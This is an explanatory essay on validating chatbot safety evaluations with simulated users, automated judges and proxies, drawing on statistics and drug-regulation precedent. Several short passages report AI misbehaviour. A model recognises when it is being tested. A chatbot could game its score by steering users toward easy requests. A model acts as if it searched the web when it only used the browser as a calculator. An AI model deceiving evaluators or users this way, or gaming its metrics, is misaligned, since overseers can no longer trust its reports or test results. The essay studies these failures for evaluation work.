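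*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out a few conditions that the correction relies on. The people in the paired cases must come from the same population as the simulated ones. If all 200 are adult volunteers, their answers can't show how large the simulation's errors are for teenagers. The researcher must also have the same background information for every case. Finally, the model must not have learned from the 200 people's answers. Learning from them, which Song and colleagues call double-dipping, makes the model's errors look too small and the confidence interval too narrow. An evaluator who keeps rewriting the simulated user's prompt until it matches those 200 people probably makes the same mistake.

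### How much do the simulated cases add?

The simple correction can be less precise than ignoring the simulation altogether. To prevent this, researchers choose how much weight $\lambda$ to give the simulated results:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\bar f_N-\bar f_n)$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the average for the $n$ people, $\bar f_n$ the average for their simulated counterparts and $\bar f_N$ the average for the other simulated cases. A weight of 0 leaves the human average, 0.42, and a weight of 1 gives the simple correction, 0.44. With $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ for the variances of human and simulated results, the variance of the estimate is

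$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}+\lambda^2\sigma_f^2\left(\frac1N+\frac1n\right)-\frac{2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(Y,f)}{n}$$

When $N$ is very large, the weight that minimises this variance is $\text{Cov}(Y,f)/\sigma_f^2$, and the variance becomes $\sigma_Y^2(1-\rho^2)/n$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and simulated results. The study is then as precise as one without simulated results that has $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many people, which is 1.1 times as many at a correlation of 0.3 and 2.8 times at 0.8. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) turns this into a rule for planning studies. If simulated results explain half the variance in human ones, which takes a correlation of about 0.7, the researcher needs half as many people.

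In the dependence example, suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 among people and 0.2 among simulated users.

| Estimate, with 95% margin of error | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated users alone | 0.30 ± 0.004 | 0.30 ± 0.004 |
| 200 people alone | 0.42 ± 0.042 | 0.42 ± 0.042 |
| Simple correction | 0.44 ± 0.043 | 0.44 ± 0.026 |
| Correction with the best weight | 0.43 ± 0.040 | 0.44 ± 0.025 |

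The simulation alone has by far the smallest margin of error, but its estimate is far from every estimate that uses human data. At a correlation of 0.3, the simple correction is slightly worse than using the 200 people's data alone, and the correction with the best weight is only slightly better.

The relevant correlation is between individual people and their simulated counterparts under the same condition. It is usually much lower than the 0.85 that Hewitt and colleagues found when comparing average effects across experiments. Hullman and colleagues report that in a study of moral dilemmas in *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025), adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions. By the formula, a gain of that size corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35.

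Human data has so far helped more by removing bias than by increasing the effective sample size. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, simulated answers to two surveys on nutrition, politics and economics. The simulated estimates were off by 24% to 86%. Correcting them with human answers reduced the bias to below 5%, but increased the effective sample size by at most 14%. They also found that, when the number of human answers is fixed, using most of them for the correction works much better than using most of them to train the model.

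Better models should increase these gains, but only up to a point, because people are inconsistent and their view on one issue is often a poor predictor of their view on another. Better statistical methods may also help. Ji and colleagues first use the human data to learn how real outcomes relate to the model's predictions, much as Persson and colleagues do, and then apply the correction. In large samples, Ji and colleagues' method is at least as precise as using the human data alone.

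A small sample of real people can give a more accurate estimate than any number of uncorrected simulated answers. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six models with the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. The average of 16 randomly chosen respondents was closer to the true average than the simulated one in more than 86% of cases, and the average of 128 respondents was closer in 97.6%. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) gives a method for choosing how many simulated answers to count, so that the confidence interval is wide enough to allow for the model's errors. For yes-or-no questions, that number can be read as the number of real people whose answers would be as informative as the model's.

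### Experiments that mix people and simulations

Researchers can estimate a treatment effect by applying the correction to each version of a chatbot and subtracting one corrected result from the other. Broska and colleagues call this a mixed-subjects design. It is still a randomised trial on people, with simulated cases added to make it more precise. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes the simulated results as additional measurements, not substitutes for human data.

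One of their methods has every simulated user try both versions. Let $S^{(1)}$ and $S^{(0)}$ be the simulated outcomes with the new and old version. The estimated effect is

$$\hat\tau=\overline{S^{(1)}-S^{(0)}}+\big(\bar Y_1-\bar S^{(1)}\big)-\big(\bar Y_0-\bar S^{(0)}\big)$$

The first term is the average change among simulated users. Each bracket is the average error for one version, found by comparing the people who used it with their simulated counterparts. If simulated dependence rises by 0.30 but the simulation is too low by 0.10 for the new version and by 0.25 for the old one, the corrected effect is $0.30+0.10-0.25=0.15$. The formula removes the difference between the two versions' errors, which is what makes an uncorrected simulation untrustworthy.

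Van Loon and Kanopka's *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026) includes an example with a $5,000 budget. At $5 a person and one cent a prediction, a researcher could recruit 1,000 people, or recruit 970 and add 7,500 simulated ones. The mixed design reduces the standard error from 0.0595 to 0.0431, as if the researcher had recruited about 1,900 people. But the data are invented, and the code that generates them produces a correlation between simulated and human outcomes of about 0.64 for one condition and 0.77 for the other. At the 0.35 implied by the moral-dilemma study, the gain in effective sample size would be closer to 14%. Researchers can run a small pilot first to estimate the correlation in their own study.

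Greater precision does not show that the simulation can predict a treatment effect. Suppose a simulation can identify which people were already lonely but cannot predict how a new chatbot will affect them. Its predictions still correlate with people's loneliness at the end of the trial, so they reduce the noise in both groups and make the comparison more precise, as a questionnaire at the start would. If each person instead tries both versions, Chen, Guo and Li show that the gain depends on how well the simulation predicts the *change* in that person, which may be much harder.

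Rare harms are a problem for any such design. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 1,000, but the simulated rate is one in 100. In about 82% of studies with 200 people, nobody is harmed and the corrected estimate is close to zero. In most of the others, one person is harmed and the estimate is about 0.5%, five times the true rate. The corrected estimates average out to the true rate over many such studies, but a company usually runs only one.

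## When could a safety decision rest on simulated results alone?

To correct a simulation, a company must keep collecting human data, which takes up the time and money that simulation was meant to save. A company that changes its chatbot hundreds of times a year would like to know which changes it can release without testing them on people. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding this.

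### Release, reject or test on people

The rule applies the many-trials method from medicine, with past product changes in place of drug trials. For each past change, the company needs two treatment effects, one from an automated test and one from a randomised test on users. These pairs show how well the automated effect predicts the effect on users. The company then chooses a level of risk, such as 10%. At that level, it releases a new change without a human test if, given the automated result, there is at most a 10% chance that the change fails to help users. It rejects the change if there is at most a 10% chance that it helps, and it tests all other changes on people.

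Schultzberg's example is an AI support agent. The automated score is the share of its replies that resolve a customer's problem correctly, and the human outcome is the share of customers who need neither a human agent nor a second contact within seven days. Past changes raised the automated score by an average of 0.5 percentage points (standard deviation 2 points) and the human outcome by an average of 0.05 points (standard deviation 0.3 points). The true effects on the two measures have an $R^2$ of 0.6, and the automated test estimates the effect of a new change with a standard error of 1 point.

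If the effects follow a joint normal distribution, the expected human effect of a change with a measured automated effect of $x$ points is

$$m(x)=0.05+0.093\,(x-0.5)$$

The actual human effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.216 points. To have at most a 10% chance of failing to help, a change needs a predicted effect at least 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or 0.277 points. The automated score must rise by at least 2.94 points to predict an effect that large. This minimum gain is a surrogate threshold effect, like the one for blood pressure and strokes. By the same reasoning, the company rejects any change that lowers the automated score by more than 3.02 points.

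About 14% of changes score above the upper threshold and 6% score below the lower one, so the company can decide about 20% without a human test. On average, 4.9% of the released changes fail to help, and the risk is lower for changes well above the upper threshold than for those just above it. A better proxy would let the company decide more changes without human tests, but even with an excellent one, more than half of the changes would still need them.

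| True $R^2$ | Gain needed for release | Released untested | Rejected untested | Tested on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

These figures assume that the company knows exactly how automated effects relate to human effects, but in practice it has to estimate this from noisy tests. In the example, a company that ignored the noise would find an $R^2$ of about 0.24 instead of 0.6. Even a company that corrects for the noise properly can be misled if it has few past changes to learn from. Schultzberg simulated companies that aimed for at most 5% of their releases to fail. With 100 past changes, 20% of the companies exceeded that limit, and with 400, 6% did.

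### A judge that is harder on one version

Automated scores usually come from an LLM judge, which sometimes makes mistakes. If its error rates are the same for the old and new versions, the errors shrink every measured effect by the same proportion but don't change its direction. A small difference in the judge's accuracy between versions can distort the comparison much more.

In Schultzberg's example, 63% of the old version's replies and 65% of the new version's are actually good, a gain of 2 points. The judge passes 5% of the bad replies from either version. It passes 90% of the old version's good replies but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because the new style is unfamiliar.

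| Share of all replies | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really good | 63% | 65% | +2.0 points |
| Good, and the judge passes them | 56.7% | 56.55% | −0.15 |
| Bad, but the judge passes them | 1.85% | 1.75% | −0.10 |
| Judge's score | 58.55% | 58.3% | −0.25 points |

The real gain of 2.0 points looks like a loss of 0.25 points. Judging more replies would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

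In a safety evaluation, the opposite error is more worrying. If a new version words its harmful replies more politely and the judge misses slightly more of them, the system will seem safer than before. An overall measure of agreement with clinicians, like the one for VERA-MH's judge, would not reveal this because it combines replies from different chatbots. To find the error, the company has to have people label a sample of replies from each version, then compare the judge's accuracy on the two samples.

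### Three attempts to predict live tests

Schultzberg tried the rule on 183 pairs of headlines from the Upworthy experiments. GPT-4o mini rated how clear each headline was about what readers would get, and the human outcome was the click rate. After correction for noise, the $R^2$ was 0.023. The estimated threshold for release was a gain of 134 points on a scale where the largest possible gain is 100, so every headline needed human testing under the rule.

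The rule defaulted to human tests when the proxy was poor, which is reassuring. But the result doesn't show that automated tests can't predict clicks, because a clear headline may well attract fewer clicks than a mysterious one. A judge that rated how tempting the headlines were might have predicted clicks better.

Researchers at Meta had much more success with a conversational assistant. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict from a reply whether the user would return within six hours. They had each version of the assistant answer the same 4,832 prompts from past conversations and scored the answers. They used earlier experiments to fit a formula relating these scores, and other facts about each version, to changes in engagement. They then applied the formula unchanged to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments.

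| Of 113 comparisons | Raw score | Frozen formula |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted a clear effect | 72 | 75 |
| Live test found the same effect | 24 | 58 |
| Live test found the opposite effect | 31 | 0 |
| Live test was inconclusive | 17 | 17 |

The formula predicted 85% of the 68 clear effects found in the live tests and never got the direction of an effect wrong. This is the best evidence so far that a company can predict live results for a chatbot without exposing anyone to the new version. But Li and colleagues use the formula only to choose which versions to test, and Meta still bases its launch decisions on live experiments.

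The main test used fixed prompts and no simulated users. In a separate analysis, the Meta team let a simulated user continue the conversations. They measured agreement with live tests using F1, a score that falls if the proxy misses real effects or predicts effects that the live test doesn't confirm. F1 rose from 68% without simulated turns to 82% with three, then fell to 76% with eight, possibly because a simulated user's departures from real behaviour accumulate over the conversation. On a larger set of comparisons, three simulated turns improved the score by only 6.6 points, with a range from −6.7 to 23.7, so the benefit is uncertain.

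The digital bank Nubank tests its customer-support agents on simulated customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between the simulated and real failure rates of four agent versions. With only four versions, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The simulated customers also wrote far more than real ones. Only 22% wrote 50 words or fewer in a whole conversation, compared with 89% of real customers.

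The bank nevertheless got useful results. It compared 29 configurations of its agent in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, chose one and improved its instructions. In a live test, the share of customers who solved their problem without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no clear change in satisfaction. Alcobaça and colleagues don't report live tests of the configurations the bank rejected after simulation, so we can't tell from their results whether one of those was better.

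### When the outcome is harm

Clicks, return visits and solved support cases are common and happen within days, so a company can collect the dozens or hundreds of human results that Schultzberg's rule needs. It would struggle to do so for suicide attempts, which are rare, or for dependence that takes six months to develop. Without any human results, the company cannot estimate a threshold, however many simulated conversations it runs.

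The rule also limits only the chance that a change fails to help, not how much harm it might do. A support company can tolerate a few releases that leave slightly more customers unsatisfied, but the acceptable risk would be much smaller if the outcome were self-harm. Lowering the limit from 10% to 1% in Schultzberg's example would raise the threshold from 2.94 points to about 5.4, and only about 1.5% of changes would meet it.

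A 1% limit also relies heavily on the assumption of normality, because it depends on the rarest outcomes. Schultzberg simulated a company that did not know its changes came from two groups. The automated score was a poor predictor for one group, which made up a fifth of the changes. The company estimated the overall $R^2$ about correctly, but 26% of its releases failed to help when it had aimed for at most 10%.

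When a company is in doubt, testing on people is a safe default for changes to headlines. But testing a change that might worsen someone's eating disorder could itself cause that harm, so the company would have to hold the change back or begin with a small, closely supervised trial that it can stop early.

Success at predicting engagement may even be a bad sign. Heavier users in the four-week trial of ChatGPT tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, so a user who returns within six hours may have found the assistant helpful or may be struggling to stay away. A proxy that Meta validated against return visits might give a higher score to a version that makes some users dependent.

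### How a good proxy goes bad

Even when a company has good human data, the relation it has established between simulated and human results can stop holding. In the Meta experiments, the raw score never predicted the wrong direction when the new version's underlying model was from the same capability tier as the old one. When the tiers differed, 31 of its 32 clear predictions were in the wrong direction. The frozen formula avoided these errors because tier was one of its inputs, and earlier experiments had shown how engagement tended to change when the tier did. It could still fail if the next generation of models didn't follow that pattern.

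Schultzberg shows that combining different kinds of change can hide such a problem. In a simulation, the automated score predicted human effects well for changes meant to resemble small edits to a chatbot's instructions ($R^2$ of 0.72), but hardly at all for changes meant to resemble swapping the model (0.02). A company that combined the two kinds found an $R^2$ of 0.27, which was too low for the edits and too high for the swaps. It aimed for at most 5% of releases to fail, but 10.6% of the model swaps it released did. A rule based on model swaps alone would have sent every model swap to a human test.

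An update to the simulator can be just as disruptive. In the τ-Bench study of customer service, changing only the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate by nearly nine points, about three times the threshold in Schultzberg's example. A company that updated its simulator between testing the old and new versions of its product could release a useless change. If it has kept earlier versions of the product, it can correct for the update without new human tests by running those versions through the new simulator and comparing the results with the human outcomes it already has.

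Real users also change what they ask as they learn what a chatbot can do. In *When Both Sides Adapt*, Li (2026) imagines an old and a new model that draft emails. Both succeed at 90% of routine emails, but the new model succeeds at 70% of difficult ones and the old model at 30%. The new model's routine drafts are more often excellent. A user who gets an excellent draft trusts the model with a difficult email next, while a user who gets a merely usable one makes another routine request.

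| Second request | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Routine requests, per 100 users | 80 | 10 |
| Difficult requests, per 100 users | 10 | 80 |
| Success rate in live use | 83.3% | 72.2% |
| Success rate on the requests the old model received | 83.3% | 87.8% |

The new model is at least as good at both kinds of email, yet it looks 11 points worse in live use. It would be 4.4 points better on the same requests, but people bring it harder ones, which lower its score by 15.6 points. Both results are correct because the tests measure different things. Similarly, a chatbot that people find easier to confide in could have more conversations about suicide, and more that go badly, while handling each one better than its predecessor would have.

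Li derives a condition under which a test on a fixed set of requests and a live test must rank the two models the same way. The new model's advantage on the fixed set has to be larger than the biggest loss that a shift in requests could cause. That loss depends on how much the mix of requests changes and how unevenly the new model performs across them. A company can estimate both from earlier releases before deciding whether it needs a live test.

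### Training against the proxy

The most predictable failure is that once developers trust a score, they look for changes that raise it, and some of those changes won't help anyone. Li points out that a chatbot can raise its average score by steering users towards easy requests. Teams may also revise a change until it just clears the threshold. Schultzberg notes that this concentrates releases near the threshold, where the risk is highest.

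Schultzberg simulated a company whose score stopped working in this way. After that point, each additional point above a gain of 2 predicted a worse result for users. The company considered 150 changes in each round and released about 19 without testing them on people. Before the score stopped working, 5% to 6% of these releases failed to help. Afterwards, 31% failed to help, or about six per round.

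The company had little chance of noticing the problem. It no longer collected human results for the changes it released, and it still ran human tests only on changes with middling scores, where the relation had barely shifted. A statistical monitor on those tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulated runs.

The company can restore the missing evidence with random audits, in which it randomly picks some of the changes it would otherwise release untested and compares them with the old version on real users. When it audited 40% of such changes, the monitor detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically three or four rounds after the problem began. The choice has to be random because staff may avoid checking the changes they are confident about, where misplaced trust in the score does the most harm. An audit need not delay a release, since the company can keep a small group of users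 on the old version for comparison.

Auditing at that rate would reduce the share of changes that the company settles without any human test from about 20% to 14%. Audits also work only for outcomes common enough to appear in them. If a harm affects one user in 100,000, an audit of a few thousand people will almost certainly include no cases, even if the change has made the harm more common.

### How a drug regulator handles weak surrogates

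The US drug regulator, the FDA, has had to decide how much to trust surrogates of very different quality. Its *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* describes three grades.

| Grade | Evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Still under evaluation | Further research |
| Reasonably likely | A strong biological or epidemiological case, but too little clinical data | Accelerated approval, with trials to follow |
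| Validated | A clear mechanism and strong clinical data that effects on the surrogate predict a specific benefit | Traditional approval |

A surrogate's grade applies to a particular use, such as using systolic blood pressure to stand in for strokes. Between 2010 and 2012, the FDA approved 45% of new drugs based on a surrogate.

Accelerated approval gives patients with serious diseases a promising drug early, but the manufacturer must still run a confirmatory trial to test whether the drug helps them live longer or feel better.

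Cancer drugs have been the main test of accelerated approval, and the results are mixed. The AACR, an association of cancer researchers, reported on a study of 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, trials had shown a clinical benefit for 43% of them, yet the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, the FDA had converted 29 approvals, and trials had shown longer survival for 14 of those. Ten others had ended in withdrawal, and seven were still waiting for a decision.

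Other studies cover different years but many of the same drugs, and their results are similar. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* examines 90 approvals from 2012 to 2020 and finds evidence of longer survival for 27, no such evidence for 30, and not enough information for the other 33. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* counts 102 confirmatory trials, a third of which found a significant gain in survival. Only 35 of the trials reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement. A drug without proven benefit may still work, since a trial can be too small or too short to show it. Even so, when experts considered a surrogate reasonably likely to predict a benefit, that benefit often wasn't demonstrated.

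The confirming trials have also been slow. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Accelerated approval*, reports the common criticism that manufacturers often finish them late or not at all. Congress gave the FDA more authority over these trials in a 2023 law, and in January 2025 the agency proposed guidance on when a trial counts as under way before approval. According to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, 18 of the 67 US cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation had passed their deadlines. When approvals based on trials without a comparison group were withdrawn, it took five years on average.

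Five years is too long for a confirmatory trial of a chatbot that its developer will replace within months. The trial would have to start before release and produce results while the system, or a successor similar enough for the results to apply, was still in use. The case for taking the risk is also usually weaker than it is for a patient with advanced cancer, who may die waiting for certainty, because most people can keep using the previous chatbot in the meantime.

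On the FDA's scale, existing tests with simulated users would be candidate surrogates for most harms to people. Clinical reasoning like that behind VERA-MH gives some support for a higher grade, but it can't replace the missing results from real people. A regulator that applied these grades to AI would also have to specify the harm, the kind of change and the group of users that each grade covers. It would need the power to make developers withdraw a system if results from real people were worse than the simulation had predicted.

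### What the evidence has to show for each use

Simulated users need the least validation when evaluators use them to find faults, because a single harmful reply to a plausible message gives the developer something to fix.

A pass is much less informative than a failure, because the simulated user may never have tried the approach that causes trouble, or the chatbot may have recognised the test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish conversations with real users from several kinds of conventional test. It labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations from each kind of test as tests, but only 5.4% of the real ones.

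To rank versions of a system using simulated results, a company needs human results for several earlier versions that differ in similar ways. The standard can be fairly low if the ranking only determines which versions to test on people next, because the human test will catch a bad choice. It has to be much higher if the company will release the top version without a human test.

Estimating how often a system misbehaves requires a realistic mix of users, so Williams and colleagues use real conversations instead of simulated users. They remove the last reply from conversations that people had with the previous model and have the unreleased model write a new one. Automated graders then count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers repeat the count on real traffic after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

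Predictions from the replayed conversations were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, they had the direction right 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts also covers, the replayed conversations gave the right direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, which was hard to beat because many of the rates had hardly changed.

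The largest forecast error was for what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error arose because the software in which they generated the replies didn't match the live product. OpenAI has since fixed the main suspected cause, but a developer could not have known before release which of the 20 forecasts would be so far off.

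These rates measure how often the model misbehaves, and estimating a rate of harm also requires evidence about people. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) uses the Oxford medical-advice study to show how much this matters. It starts from the models' 95% accuracy at naming a relevant condition and removes one favourable assumption at a time.

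| Situation | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers a doctor's complete description | 95% | |
| Model answers a single message written by a participant | 83% | 12 points |
| Model talks with the participant over several turns | 64% | 19 points |
| Participant gives the final answer | 34% | 30 points |

Developers could discover the first 31 points of the drop by collecting realistic conversations. The other 30 depend on what people do with the chatbot's suggestions, which conversations alone can't reveal. The nearly equal split is particular to this study, but separating the two parts is useful for planning. Raman and colleagues suggest testing the assumptions in stages, so that an evaluator checks what can be learned from conversations before moving on to costly studies of people.

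Declaring a system safe is the most demanding use, because it requires evidence that serious harms are absent, including rare ones. Trials with people also struggle here. If a harm affects a proportion $p$ of users, the chance of seeing no cases among $n$ people is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, of

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A trial of 30,000 people in which nobody came to harm would show only that the rate of harm was probably below one in 10,000. Among 100 million users, close to 10,000 people could still be harmed. Comparing two versions of an AI system would take even more participants. A company would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from one case in 10,000 to two.

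Simulations can be much larger, but this solves only part of the problem. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed ones. Even if a company simulated enough conversations to put a very low limit on the failure rate, that limit would apply only to the simulated users. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for the oversampling. This helps with dangers developers can anticipate, but not with those that arise only when a new model can do something earlier models could not.

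Much of the evidence about rare harms can come only after release. A company can start with 30,000 users and expand tenfold at each step while it watches for injuries. If it finds none, the injury rate is probably below one in 10,000 after the first step, one in 100,000 after the second and one in a million after the third. This works only if the company hears about the injuries, and people rarely tell a chatbot's developer that they have lost their savings or stopped taking their medicine. If the company learns of one case in ten, having no reports from the first 30,000 users shows only that the rate is probably below one in 1,000.
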